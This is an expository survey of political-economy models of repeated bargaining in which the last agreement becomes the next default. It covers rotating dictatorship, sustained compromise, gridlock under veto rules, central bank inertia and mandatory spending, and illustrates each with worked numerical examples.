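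Battaglini and Palfrey (2006), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, reached similar conclusions by computer. In their model, three legislators divide 60 units in steps of five, with a discount factor of 0.83. They computed the equilibrium by starting from random behavior and gradually removing the randomness. With linear utility, once one legislator had most of the money, one legislator always got most of it in the next round too, and each of the three had about a one in three chance of being that legislator. A roughly equal division was followed more than 90 percent of the time by a division between two legislators. With much more concave utility, so that extra money was worth far less to a legislator who already had a lot, equilibrium outcomes were more equal.

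### What the swings cost

A rotating dictatorship is efficient in the sense that it wastes no money. The legislators divide a full dollar every round and never lose one to delay. With equal chances of proposing, each of them averages 33.3 cents a round. Before anyone knows who will propose, risk-neutral legislators therefore value this arrangement exactly as much as equal shares in every round.

Risk-averse legislators are worse off when the whole dollar rotates among them than when each gets a sure third. With square-root utility, a sure third gives √(1/3), or about 0.577, a round. Rotation gives a utility of 1 in one round out of three and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.333, which is also the utility of a guaranteed ninth of a dollar, or about 11 cents. A legislator would therefore give up as much as 22 of her average 33 cents a round to avoid the swings. This assumes that she can't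 save money from a good round for a bad one, which is roughly true of a district that needs its clinic open every year but may not be true of one building a single bridge.

These figures measure how much the rotation would hurt such legislators, but they don't show that the legislators would end up in it. The proposer's choice depends on how long a shared division would last. At δ = 0.9, taking everything and then returning to rotation gives a proposer with square-root utility 1 + 0.9 × 3.333, or 4.00. Equal sharing forever would give her 5.77, so she would share if later proposers did the same. If rotation resumed after one round of sharing, she would get only 3.58. A risk-neutral proposer would refuse even permanent equal thirds, because they would give her 3.33 and taking everything would give her 4.00.

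Kalandrakis proves that rotation is an equilibrium for risk-neutral legislators, but not that it is the only one. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, find another equilibrium in the same game when δ is above 3/4, in which two legislators keep half the dollar each. Bowen and Zahran (2012), in *On dynamic compromise*, show that a division among more than a bare majority can last if legislators are risk-averse and neither too patient nor too impatient, and the initial shares are not too unequal.

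## The case that a fair division can last

Legislatures that need only a bare majority to pass a spending program usually spread the money across more districts than that majority requires. Baron and Bowen cite several studies that found this pattern. A rotating dictatorship would not produce it, so theorists have looked for equilibria in which sharing lasts. One explanation is that legislators remember who broke the last deal.

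Epple and Riordan (1987), in *Cooperation and punishment under repeated majority voting*, let strategies depend on the whole history of play. A legislator who breaks an agreement faces permanent banishment from later ones. As a rough illustration, suppose three risk-neutral legislators share a dollar equally each round, and one of them takes all of it. She gets 1 today and nothing afterwards. Equal shares forever would have given her 1/(3(1 − δ)), which is more than 1 if δ is above 2/3. Rotation is a much weaker threat, because it still gives her a third of a dollar on average. Banishment works only if the threat extends to anyone who deals with her, because a banished legislator would sell her vote for almost nothing and the others would be tempted to buy it.

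Epple and Riordan give two examples from the US Senate. James Buckley, a senator from New York, tried in committee to delete 44 public works projects. The other members voted down all his amendments except those that cut projects in New York. After Senator Proxmire supported cuts to the Interior Department's budget, a conference committee of the two chambers removed a project he favored.

The model fits these stories imperfectly, as Epple and Riordan acknowledge. Banishment in the model lasts forever and never happens, since the threat is enough. They also consider it a weakness that banishment can sustain so many divisions, because the theory then predicts little. They get a sharper prediction by assuming that legislators choose the agreement before knowing what position each will be in. Under certain conditions, everyone would then favor equal shares, a common interest that legislators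 who already know their positions don't have.

### How patience can undermine sharing

Markov strategies rule out banishment, because legislators can't tell from the default who broke the previous agreement. They can still expect a breach to lead to worse bargaining for everyone. Rotating dictatorship could be such a threat if legislators are risk-averse.

Bowen and Zahran find that compromise can last among risk-averse legislators. According to Kalandrakis, this compromise builds on the rotating-dictator equilibrium. The legislators must be neither too impatient nor too patient, and Anesi and Seidmann (2015), in *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default*, add that the starting division must use the whole dollar. If the starting division is very unequal, the legislators never compromise, and Bowen and Zahran show that the lasting compromise depends on this possibility.

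It is easy to see why impatient legislators would break a fair division, but less easy to see why very patient ones would. The following constructed example is much simpler than Bowen and Zahran's model. Three legislators have square-root utility and start with equal shares. If anyone breaks equality, rotating dictatorship begins in the next round. (In the full game it might take longer.) A partner who helps to break equality for a share x gets √x today and an average of 1/3 in every later round. She agrees only if

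√x + δ/(3(1 − δ)) ≥ √(1/3)/(1 − δ).

The proposer needs at least as much for herself, so she gains from breaking equality only if half a dollar each would satisfy them both, which requires δ to be below about 0.35.

The threat must also be credible. Once rotation has begun, a proposer can take everything or offer to restore equal shares, which the other two would accept. She prefers to restore them if

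√(1/3)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ/(3(1 − δ)),

which holds when δ is above about 0.63.

| Discount factor | Lowest price of a vote to break equality | Proposer's payoff under rotation if she takes everything | Her payoff if she restores equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41 cents | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 67 cents | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | More than a dollar | 4.00 | 5.77 |

At δ = 0.2, the proposer can pay 41 cents for a vote and keep 59, which is enough to make up for the later rotation. At 0.5, she would keep only 33 cents, so she leaves the equal division in place. At 0.9, a partner who expected rotation would reject any offer the proposer could afford, but nobody should expect rotation, because the next proposer would rather return to equal shares. Patient legislators therefore have no reason to keep the agreement, since a breach would cause no lasting loss. A partner would accept 33.3 cents,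 and the proposer would keep 66.7.

Bowen and Zahran also find that compromise is possible over a wider range of discount factors in larger legislatures, which they call counterintuitive. The same is true in the constructed example, where the threat of rotation works for discount factors from about 0.35 to 0.63 with three legislators, from 0.34 to 0.69 with five, and from 0.31 to 0.91 with 101. In a legislature of 101, a dictator who restored equality would give up a whole dollar today for about one cent a round. Only an extremely patient dictator would do that, so the threat remains credible at higher levels of patience.

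### Coalitions that expect to be replaced

Legislators who aren't risk-averse can also sustain some sharing. In Baron and Bowen's equilibrium of the dollar game, the two legislators who keep half a dollar each stay together because breaking up would restart the search for partners. If the default is anything other than an even split between two legislators, the next proposer picks one of the other two at random and offers her half. Before the proposer and her partner are chosen, each legislator expects a third of a dollar on average.

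At δ = 0.9, a member of a lasting coalition gets 50 cents a round, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or $5.00. If she took the whole dollar today, she would expect a third of a dollar in each later round, for a total value of $4.00. She would gain 50 cents today but lose δ/(6(1 − δ)), or $1.50, in later rounds. The gain and loss are equal at δ = 3/4, so above that level a member refuses every offer that would send the legislature back to choosing partners.

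The coalition also has to survive an offer of half a dollar from the excluded legislator to one of its members. A member who accepted would move from one lasting coalition to another, so she is indifferent. Baron and Bowen assume that indifferent legislators vote for the default. Under the opposite rule, which Kalandrakis uses in the rotating dictatorship, this offer would break the coalition.

The founder of the coalition has to share equally even though she made the offer. If she kept 60 cents and gave her partner 40, nobody would expect the division to last, and the next proposer would choose a partner again. The equal split is fair only between the two members, since the third legislator gets nothing in every round. In an extension, Baron and Bowen let the outcome differ from the policy the legislators passed, perhaps because an agency carries it out differently. The founder can then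 keep more than her partner, and some coalitions survive small departures from the agreed division but dissolve after large ones.

The same threat can't protect equal shares among three risk-neutral legislators, because each would still expect a third on average after a breach.

### Wasting money to protect equal shares

*Fully Absorbing Dynamic Compromise* (Richter, 2014) allows proposals that leave part of the dollar undivided. There is then a Markov perfect equilibrium in which patient legislators reach equal shares from any starting division and never leave them. The result also holds under other voting rules short of unanimity, and when the current proposer is likely, but not certain, to propose again. As Anesi and Seidmann explain, wasteful offers in this equilibrium serve only to punish deviations, so no money is lost as long as everyone follows it.

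A constructed example, simpler than Richter's equilibrium, shows how a legislator might propose to waste money that she could keep. Three risk-neutral legislators start with equal shares. After a breach, the next proposer takes a third of the dollar, gives a third to a partner picked at random, and leaves the rest unspent. Everyone expects this division, like equal shares, to last, and expects the next proposer to replace any other division in the same way.

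The proposer can't improve on her third by keeping the unspent money, because the larger share would last only one round. Giving the money to the excluded legislator wouldn't raise her own payoff, so she has no reason to prefer that. After a breach, each legislator therefore expects an average of 22.2 cents a round. At δ = 0.9, even a legislator who could take the whole dollar today would get a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2.22, or 3.00. Equal shares forever are worth 3.33, so she leaves them in place. In this example the waste would be permanent, whereas Richter's legislators eventually return to equal shares.

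After a breach, legislators could all agree to cancel the punishment and divide the full dollar without making anyone worse off. If they expected to do this, the threat of waste would no longer deter a breach.

### When almost any division can last

Waste can also be part of the agreement itself. In Anesi and Seidmann's leading example, three equally patient, risk-neutral legislators start with a default of zero for everyone. Each plans to make a different offer whenever the default is not already one of these three divisions:

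| Proposer | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Legislator 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Legislator 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If δ is above 12/13, or about 0.92, the first offer passes and stays in force forever. Suppose legislator 1 proposes first and δ is 0.95. Legislators 1 and 2 could vote for half a dollar each, but the next round would replace that division with one of the three in the table. Legislator 1 would then have a one-in-three chance of getting only a sixth of a dollar, and would average 5/18 of a dollar a round. Including the half dollar today, her discounted total would be 5.78, compared with 6.67 if she keeps her current third of a dollar every round.

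She would also vote against giving the unspent sixth to legislator 3, even though nobody would lose money in the current round. The result would be equal thirds, which isn't one of the three divisions the legislators expect to last, so it would put the whole agreement at risk. Legislator 2 would vote no for the same reason. They waste a sixth of the dollar every round because they can't commit to keeping the equal division.

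Anesi and Seidmann's Theorem 1 generalizes the example to any voting rule short of unanimity, and allows risk aversion, unequal chances of proposing and different discount factors. If everyone is patient enough, any division that gives something to at least a winning majority can be the permanent outcome of some equilibrium. The dollar could be split equally or into 98, 1 and 1 cents, or nearly all of it could be wasted.

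Their general method can produce exactly equal shares without waste or risk aversion. Suppose that legislator 1 would propose equal thirds, legislator 2 would propose 30.3, 33.3 and 36.3 cents, and legislator 3 would propose 33.3, 30.3 and 36.3. If legislator 1 goes first, equal thirds passes. After a breach, legislators 1 and 2 would each expect an average of 32.3 cents a round, one cent less than now. At δ = 0.99, keeping equal thirds is worth $33.30 in total to each of them, while taking the whole dollar today and breaching the agreement is worth only $33.00. Legislator 3 would gain from a breach but can't get a second vote for one. The shares are exactly equal only if legislator 1 proposes first, although the other two proposals come close.

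Anesi and Seidmann find that under unanimity, equilibrium payoffs are unique and nothing is wasted. If the starting default is zero for everyone, the first offer passes and lasts forever, with the same shares as when bargaining stops at the first deal. For three equally patient, risk-neutral legislators with equal chances of proposing and δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 40 cents of the dollar and the others get 30 each. The shares approach equal thirds as δ approaches 1. Patience therefore makes the division fairer without any threat of punishment, but the result depends on a starting default that gives nobody an advantage.

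Even a permanent division that uses the whole dollar can be inefficient if the parties are not equally patient. Suppose one party has a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5. The patient party could give up 10 cents today in return for 15 cents next round. She values the later payment at 13.5 cents today, while it costs the impatient party only 7.5 cents in today's terms, so both gain. But under an inherited default, they can't be sure that the promised payment will be made. Anesi and Seidmann prove that when utility is linear and every party has a different discount factor, majority bargaining is inefficient in every equilibrium where behavior depends only on past outcomes, which includes every Markov perfect equilibrium.

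### Two parties that can commit to their demands

The majority-rule constructions depend on shifting coalitions, which don't exist with only two parties. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows how two parties can sustain a fair division without using waste as a punishment. The model has no proposer. In each round the parties have one unit of surplus to divide, and each chooses whether to stay flexible or to commit to demanding between half and all of it. Committing costs a small amount c. For example, a union leader might commit by publicly promising to resign unless wages rise by 50 percent, which would make it very hard to accept much less.

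Each round can end in one of four ways:

- If both parties stay flexible, the default applies.
- If only one commits, it gets what it demanded and the other gets the rest.
- If both commit to half, each gets half.
- If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole, they lose that round's surplus and still pay c.

The default is the division from the last round in which the two parties divided the surplus. A conflict destroys the current surplus but does not change the default. Both parties are risk-averse, so equal shares give them the highest possible total utility.

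Pei first considers a benchmark in which the parties' actions don't affect the default. No party then ever commits to less than the whole surplus. Two commitments are compatible only if both are for half. But at least one party already gets half or more under the default, and because commitment is costly, it won't commit to a share no better than that. A commitment can therefore succeed only against a flexible opponent, and then demanding everything costs no more than demanding part. The parties' average payoffs add up to no more than 1, whereas equal shares would give a total of about 1.41 with square-root utility.

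An inherited default gives each party a strong reason to accept the cost of committing to half, because a party without a commitment could lose out in every later round as well as the current one. This holds even though taking everything today also brings a better starting point tomorrow, which might seem to make the parties more aggressive. By Pei's Theorem 1, if the starting default gives both parties something, there are Markov perfect equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every round as the parties become very patient and the cost of commitment becomes very small.

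The parties can't commit to half with certainty. If one were sure to do so, the other could save c by staying flexible, and the first would then want to demand everything. In equilibrium, each party mixes between committing to half, staying flexible and demanding the whole surplus. Pei's equations give the exact odds for any case. With square-root utility, c = 0.01, δ = 0.99 and an equal default, each party commits to half 97.6 percent of the time, stays flexible 2.4 percent of the time and demands everything about once in 6,900 rounds.

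These odds make each party indifferent among its three choices. If the utility of getting everything in one round is 1, staying flexible avoids a loss of 0.01. But if the other party demands everything in that round, the flexible party gets nothing now and can expect nothing later. That future is worth about 69, so a 1-in-6,900 chance of losing it offsets the 0.01. A party that demands everything instead of half gains about 29 if the other party is flexible. If the other party has committed to half, the demand causes a conflict and the party making it loses 0.71, the utility of half the surplus. Since the other party commits to half about 41 times as often as it stays flexible, the expected gain and loss are equal.

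At these odds, conflict occurs about once in 3,500 rounds, and one party takes everything about once in 150,000. Each party's average payoff is 0.697 a round, close to the 0.707 it would get from equal shares with no commitment costs.

If one party takes everything, it almost always commits to taking everything again in the next round, and the other almost always gives way. Their average payoffs are then about 0.99 and 0. Very little is wasted, so the parties have almost nothing to gain jointly by ending this arrangement. The winner also expects to keep the surplus, so it has no reason to restore equal shares, and patience doesn't weaken the threat. In the square-root example with rotating dictatorship, by contrast, a patient dictator wanted to restore equality because she expected to lose the dollar soon.

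Pei calls these equilibria asymptotically renegotiation-proof. At every default, including those the parties would almost never reach, both their current-round payoffs and their continuation values must come close to the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain without a loss to the other. Two risk-averse parties who took turns receiving everything would meet the requirement for current payoffs but not the one for continuation values. According to Pei, the efficient equilibria of Epple and Riordan and of Richter rely on punishments that fail this test.

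Theorem 1 proves that such equilibria exist, but doesn't rule out others. Pei describes one continuation in which, once one party's default share is the whole surplus, both parties demand everything almost all the time and destroy most of it. The strategies Pei constructs also depend on the starting default. If the parties start with equal shares, a later shift to a 70–30 default would let the stronger party take everything, but if they start at 70–30, patient parties with low commitment costs move to equal shares. The same default can therefore lead to nearly opposite outcomes, depending on which equilibrium the parties expect.

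## The case that an inherited default produces deadlock

In most of the models so far, each party's preferences stay the same from round to round. Dziuda and Loeper let preferences change with circumstances, and use public spending as their main example. Both parties in a legislature may want to spend more in a recession to support growth and spend less in a boom to control the debt, but in normal times they disagree. A fiscally conservative party that agrees to higher spending in a recession can expect the other party to block cuts once the economy recovers, so it may vote against an increase that it currently wants. The other party may likewise refuse cuts in a boom because it expects the conservative party to block later increases.

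In the published 2016 version of their paper, Dziuda and Loeper conclude that under certain conditions the parties never agree to change anything. This can happen even if their preferences are very similar, provided they are patient enough.

### Which default a party defends

Consider a model with two policies, L and R, in which both parties must agree to any change. In equilibrium, each party votes for R if R's advantage over L in the current round is above a cutoff, and for L otherwise. The cutoff would be zero if today's policy had no effect on tomorrow's default. A party that wants R to be the next round's default has a negative cutoff, so it sometimes votes for R even when L is better for it in the current round. Dziuda and Loeper call this strategic bias partisanship.

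This constructed example keeps their rules but uses simpler numbers. Policy L always gives both parties a payoff of zero. Policy R gives the right party a + ε and the left party −a + ε. Here a measures how far each party leans to its own side, and ε is a shock that affects both parties equally and is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. If a is 0.2, both parties prefer R when ε is above 0.2 and L when it is below −0.2. They disagree in the 20 percent of rounds when ε falls between those values.

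The inherited default matters only when the parties vote differently, because otherwise they adopt the same policy whatever the default. Each party therefore defends the policy it expects to want when they disagree, which may not be the one it prefers on average. Suppose R's payoff rises by 0.3 for both parties, to 0.5 + ε for the right and 0.1 + ε for the left. The left now prefers R on average. But the parties disagree when ε is between −0.5 and −0.1, and in those rounds the left prefers L by an average of 0.2, so it defends L. Dziuda and Loeper conclude that a legislator's bias on fiscal policy depends on whether she has more or less faith in public spending than her colleagues, not on how much faith she has.

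### How expected disagreement leads to more disagreement

If each party in the symmetric version shifts its cutoff by c in favor of its own side, the right votes for R unless it prefers L by more than c, and the left votes for L unless it prefers R by more than c. Their votes then differ whenever ε is between −(a + c) and a + c, which happens with probability a + c as long as a + c is below 1.

When the votes differ, inheriting the right default is worth an average of a to a party in that round, plus c for the better default it carries forward. The expected advantage is therefore (a + c)(a + c), and discounting it by one round gives the equation for the cutoff:

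c = δ(a + c)².

The shift c appears on both sides. If the parties expect more disagreement, the default becomes more valuable, so they defend it more strongly and disagree more often. The table shows the equilibrium with the least disagreement when the discount factor δ is 0.9. Keeping either policy forever gives the two parties a combined average payoff of zero, so all of their gains come from changing policy as circumstances change. The last column shows how much of these gains they lose compared with voting on current preferences.

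| Lean, a | Rounds in which preferences clash | Rounds in which votes clash | Shift in cutoff, c | Combined gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 26% | 0.06 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 38% | 0.13 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 100% | 2.70 | 100% |

At a = 0.3 the equation has no solution with a + c below 1, so gridlock is the only remaining equilibrium. The milder equilibrium disappears once a exceeds 1/(4δ), or about 0.278. As a crosses that threshold, the share of rounds in which votes clash jumps from about 55 percent to 100 percent, even though the parties' preferences have barely changed.

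In a version with a known last round, the bias builds up backward from that round. Dziuda and Loeper prove that such a game has only one equilibrium. In the last round the parties vote on their current preferences, so at a = 0.3 their votes clash 30 percent of the time. One round earlier, they consider that the default may matter in the last round, and the figure rises to 38 percent. It is 64 percent ten rounds before the end and 100 percent seventeen or more rounds before the end. At a = 0.2, the figure levels off at 26 percent.

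Without a last round, however, gridlock is also an equilibrium at a = 0.2. Suppose R is the default and the right party expects that if it ever gives up R, the left will never let it return. R is worth an average of 0.2 a round to the right, so losing it for good would cost 1.8 in discounted future value. Even in the worst possible round, when ε is −1, keeping R costs only 0.8. The right therefore never agrees to L, and the left has the same reason never to agree to R when L is the default. (There is a third equilibrium, in which votes clash in 85 percent of rounds.)

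Both parties would be better off in the milder equilibrium than in gridlock. In the long run, the milder equilibrium gives the right an average of 0.33 a round and the left 0.13. Gridlock gives them 0.2 and −0.2 if it begins at R, and 0 each if it begins at L. Dziuda and Loeper prove that when one party always likes R at least as much as the other does, an equilibrium with smaller biases is better for both. They focus on the least biased equilibrium, which is also the limit of equilibrium play in the finite game as the number of rounds increases.

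The 2016 claim about very similar parties can be checked in the example. Gridlock is an equilibrium whenever a is at least 1 − δ, so a lean of 0.01 is enough if δ is 0.99. But parties this similar also have an equilibrium in which they vote almost exactly as they currently prefer, so they end up in gridlock only if they expect it. When a is above 0.25, however, gridlock is the only equilibrium for sufficiently patient parties.

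Patience produces deadlock only if each party also expects the other to hold on to whatever it gains. In the milder equilibrium, the advantage of a good default ends as soon as both parties vote for the same policy, so even a very patient party has only a limited reason to defend that default. At a = 0.2, the parties would vote for different policies in only about 28 percent of rounds as δ approached 1.

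### What could break the deadlock

Gridlock can leave a party worse off than having no vote at all. In some cases, according to Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 version, both players would give up their veto and let the opponent decide alone. This is true in the constructed example at a = 0.3. If L, the left's favorite policy, stays in force forever, the left's payoff is zero. If the right could choose the policy alone, it would choose R whenever ε was above −0.3. The left would then average about 0.03 a round, because the right would often choose R when the left also wanted it.

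Payments between the parties could also end the deadlock. Suppose the default is R, a is 0.3 and ε is −1, so both parties currently want L. By giving up R, the right would gain 0.7 today but lose 2.7 in later rounds, so it would need a payment of at least 2.0. The left would gain 1.3 today and 2.7 later, so it would pay up to 4.0. These figures assume that neither party expects any payments in later rounds. Dziuda and Loeper expect their main results to hold with more than two policies, but only if the parties can't transfer payoffs in this way. In a legislature, a payment might be spending in a member's district. The argument for deadlock is therefore stronger for civil liberties or immigration than for a budget dispute in which one side can compensate the other.

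Parties can also escape deadlock by choosing a worse policy. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, show that a reluctant party may accept a policy that is worse than another for both sides in all circumstances, because the other side will be more willing to repeal it. For example, economists generally consider a carbon tax a cheaper way to reduce emissions than detailed regulation of power plants. But the tax also raises money, which makes it harder to repeal. In 2008 the conservative commentator Jim Manzi called it "a one-way door". A party that doubts the need for either policy might therefore prefer the regulation.

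Having a less efficient policy available helps only if the parties' differences are moderate. It can then make both parties better off, because it lets them act in a crisis when they would otherwise do nothing. Similar parties can expect to agree on when to repeal the better policy, so they don't need the worse one. If the parties are far apart, the more enthusiastic one will defend even the worse policy, so its inefficiency gains them nothing. An expiry date in the law can serve a similar purpose to the less efficient policy.

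The constructed example also assumes that the right party always likes R more than the left does. Gridlock can occur without this assumption, but the default each party will defend is harder to predict. When preferences vary independently, Dziuda and Loeper find a case with several equilibria, including some in which each party defends the policy one would expect the other to defend.

### More voters, and rules that backfire

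Dziuda and Loeper extend the model to any number of players by ranking them from the most to the least favorable to R. The outcome depends on two of them, the player whose vote is needed to replace L with R and the player whose vote is needed to replace R with L. The legislature then behaves like the two-party game between them.

To see the voting rule's effect, suppose five legislators have leans of 0.3, 0.15, 0, −0.15 and −0.3 toward R, face the same shocks as before and have a discount factor of 0.9. If three votes are enough, the middle legislator is decisive in both directions. She can always get the policy she currently wants, so she has no reason to care about the default. If four are needed, the second and fourth legislators are decisive. Their preferences clash in 15 percent of rounds, and in the milder equilibrium their votes clash in 18 percent. Under unanimity, the first and fifth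 are decisive. Their preferences clash in only 30 percent of rounds, yet the policy never changes.

A stricter rule therefore slows change both because more people have to agree and because those whose agreement is necessary become less willing to give it. Dziuda and Loeper prove that if the members' leans are symmetric and they all face the same shocks, their combined payoff never rises, and may fall, as the required majority grows. Some members, particularly those near the extremes, may still gain from a stricter rule because it may make someone with similar views decisive.

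The problem persists in most real legislatures even under simple majority rule, because a bill usually has to pass more than one vote. Two chambers, a presidential veto or a constitutional court can create two different decisive players even if each body decides by majority. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018), the strategic bias increases with the degree of consensus required, the volatility of circumstances and the expected distance between future policymakers. Studies that ignore this bias therefore underestimate how much checks and balances slow change.

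A rule that favors one policy can have the opposite effect. In a numerical example from Dziuda and Loeper, three legislators start with simple majority rule. A new rule then makes R easier to keep by requiring all three votes to replace it with L, while two votes can still replace L with R. Legislator 1 leans toward R by 0.3, legislator 2 leans toward L by 0.5, and legislator 3 leans further toward L. The shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

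Under simple majority, L is in force 69 percent of the time. If the legislators voted only on their current preferences, the new rule would reduce this to 55 percent. In equilibrium, the share instead rises to 99.96 percent. Legislator 2 can bring in R by voting with legislator 1, but under the new rule she needs legislator 1's consent to remove it, so she almost never votes to bring it in.

Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this could happen with US budget rules. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can filibuster a provision of a budget reconciliation bill that would increase the deficit beyond the years the bill covers, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 votes. A provision that reduces the deficit needs only a simple majority. The rule is meant to restrain deficits, but Democrats might refuse to reduce a deficit in good times if they expect to have trouble increasing it again in a recession.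 The example shows that such a reversal is possible, though not that it has happened in Congress. The 2018 article makes the weaker but more general claim that strategic voting works against whatever bias a rule contains, and that earlier studies therefore overestimated the effect of fiscally conservative procedures.

### Evidence from central banks

Central banks are a convenient setting for studying this inertia, because economic conditions change between meetings while the last agreed interest rate stays in force. *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia 2005, a working version of an article published in 2008) models a committee in which a permanent chair proposes a rate and a second member accepts or rejects it. The second member can stand for the median of a larger committee that votes by majority. Because only the chair can make proposals,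 the median doesn't have full control despite majority rule.

Suppose the chair wants a rate of 4 percent and the other member wants 2 percent when they disagree, and both want 3 percent when they agree. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia solve a case with one more meeting to come, a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance that members who agree now will disagree next time. This probability roughly matches the Bank of England's voting record from 1997 to 2005. With these illustrative rates, a chair who inherits 4 percent proposes a cut to only 3.2 percent, although both members currently want 3. Any inherited rate from 2.8 to 3.2 percent stays in force. At 3.1 percent, for example, the chair won't propose a cut, which would weaken her position at the next meeting, and the other member would reject an increase.

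Central banks leave interest rates unchanged most of the time. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia collected decisions by the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada up to March 2005, starting in 1987 for the Federal Reserve and in the late 1990s for the others. At all four, the most common decision by far was no change.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia simulated 10,000 decisions to see whether their model would produce this pattern. They used six possible economic situations and counted only the meetings at which the situation had changed. When preferences evolved slowly, the committee left the rate unchanged at 75 percent of these meetings, while a chair deciding alone always changed it. A committee with a fixed default made no change at 51 percent of the meetings or fewer, depending on the default. The inherited default therefore seems to add to the inertia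 caused by disagreement alone. But the figures depend on the parameters they chose, and they point out that a single central banker who faces a fixed cost for every change would also leave the rate alone after small shocks.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, later compared four models using the decisions of five central banks (the four above and Sweden's Riksbank). In the consensus model, changing the rate requires a supermajority. In the agenda-setting model, the chair controls which proposals reach a vote. In the third model the chair has all the power, and in the fourth the median member does. They estimated each model by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed decisions most probable. The consensus model fitted best at all five banks, despite the banks' different formal procedures.

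This result supports one part of the case for deadlock, that these committees act as if a change needs broader support than the median member's. Dziuda and Loeper's mechanism would have no effect if the median member decided alone. But the four models differ in who has to agree, and a supermajority requirement leaves the rate unchanged in some meetings even if members vote purely on their current preferences. In the constructed example at a = 0.2, such a requirement would explain deadlock in the 20 percent of rounds in which preferences clash. Strategic voting adds only another 6 percentage points, and comparing the four models does not isolate this effect.

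The decisions don't identify the voting procedure either. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020), Riboni and Ruge-Murcia describe the supermajority requirement in their earlier model as ad hoc and replace it with a procedure in which the median member can make counterproposals to the chair. When counterproposals are moderately likely, the outcome resembles the consensus model's. They find that this version fits Federal Reserve data from October 1974 to December 2008 better than one in which the chair decides alone, both overall and under each of the five chairs. Members in this model judge a rate by its expected effect on inflation, without considering the default it leaves for the next meeting. A committee can therefore produce the consensus pattern without strategic positioning.

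Direct evidence of gridlock would have to show that members kept a rate they all wanted to change. Meeting transcripts record what members said they wanted, but Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that members, especially the chair, already take into account what others will accept when they speak.

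## The case that an inherited default protects the weaker party

When either party can block change, each can stop the other from cutting its share. This matters most to a party out of power, which can't make proposals and may have little influence beyond its vote. The 2014 budget model by Bowen and colleagues is the best-known argument that an inherited default protects such a party. Each round, two equally patient parties divide a fixed budget between a public good, which they may value differently, and private transfers to their own supporters. One party proposes a budget and the other accepts or refuses it. If the other party refuses, spending on the public good continues only if it is mandatory.

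Bowen and colleagues find that mandatory programs lead to more spending on the public good than discretionary programs do. Both parties also expect to do better under mandatory programs if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and polarization is low.

### How a program insures the party out of power

A constructed example shows where the three conditions come from. The budget is 100. Each party's payoff in a round is the private transfers its supporters receive plus 8√g, where g is spending on the public good. The parties' combined payoff, 100 − g + 16√g, is highest at g = 64, but a party that counts only its own benefit would choose g = 16.

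If all spending lapses without a deal, the opposition gets nothing by refusing. The proposer can therefore spend 16 on the public good and give the other 84 to its own supporters. If a program of 64 continues by default, the opposition can refuse any cut, and the proposer would lose by paying for its consent. Cutting the program to 49, for example, frees 15 but reduces each party's benefits by 8. After compensating the opposition, the proposer would have 7 left to cover its own loss of 8. The program therefore stays at 64, and the proposer's supporters get the remaining 36.

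| Payoff per round | All spending lapses | A program of 64 continues |
|---|---|---|
| In power | 116 | 100 |
| In opposition | 32 | 64 |
| Average with equal time in power | 74 | 82 |

The result holds however many rounds remain, because each party can, by keeping the program, secure 100 when in power and 64 when in opposition, and the two together can get at most 164.

A party in power that agrees to such a program gives up 16 in every round it governs and gains 32 in every round it doesn't. If q is the chance that the governing party keeps power from one round to the next, the program benefits the party now in power when

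δ(2 − q) > 1.

The governing party gains as long as its chance of staying in power is below 89 percent at δ = 0.9, or below 33 percent at δ = 0.6. A party that is impatient or expects to govern for a long time has little use for the insurance.

Polarization can make the program harmful to the party that values the public good less. If the 8 in the payoffs becomes 7 for that party and 9 for the other, and they spend equal time in power, the program still raises its average payoff, but only from 71.9 to 74. With 6 and 10, the program lowers its average from 69.5 to 66. Even its favorite permanent level of public spending, 36, would give it only 68, less than the 69.5 it gets when it can cut the public good whenever it governs.

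### Protection covers only what the parties inherit

Like the 2014 model, the example treats private transfers as linear, so supporters don't mind receiving a lot in one round and nothing in the next. Azzimonti, Mihalache and Karpuska (2020), in *Bargaining over Mandatory Spending and Entitlements*, drop this assumption and solve the model numerically. An inherited default for the public good still benefits both parties, but spending on it is no longer efficient. The parties spend too much on the public good because it is the easiest thing for them to agree on.

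They also study what happens when the parties inherit private transfers instead, as they do with entitlement programs. Each proposer then has a reason to give its supporters large transfers now, since these will be hard to take away later. This leaves less for the public good. Supporters' incomes become steadier, and both parties gain if power changes hands often. But if power is persistent enough, the rule can't make both parties better off than discretionary spending would, and the opposition may be worse off, even though the governing party would always want to introduce the rule. This limits the case for mandatory spending in the United States, where the largest mandatory programs, Social Security and Medicare, are entitlements.

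Flamini (2023), in *The Role of the Status-Quo in Dynamic Bargaining*, adds investment. Two parties decide how much of a surplus to invest and how to divide the rest, and investment determines the size of the next surplus. If they inherit the whole agreement, they keep it when it is efficient and otherwise replace it with an efficient one. In the two-round version, the first proposer takes all the gain.

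For example, suppose two business partners have a discount factor of 0.9, and their capital wears out after one round. They inherit a contract that invests 10 percent of the surplus and gives each of them half of the rest. By Flamini's formula, the first proposer raises investment to 47 percent and takes 68 percent of what remains for consumption. The other partner's share drops from 50 to 32 percent, but the extra investment makes the second-round surplus much larger, so that partner ends up exactly as well off as under the old contract. The inherited contract protects that partner from a loss but doesn't give them any of the gain.

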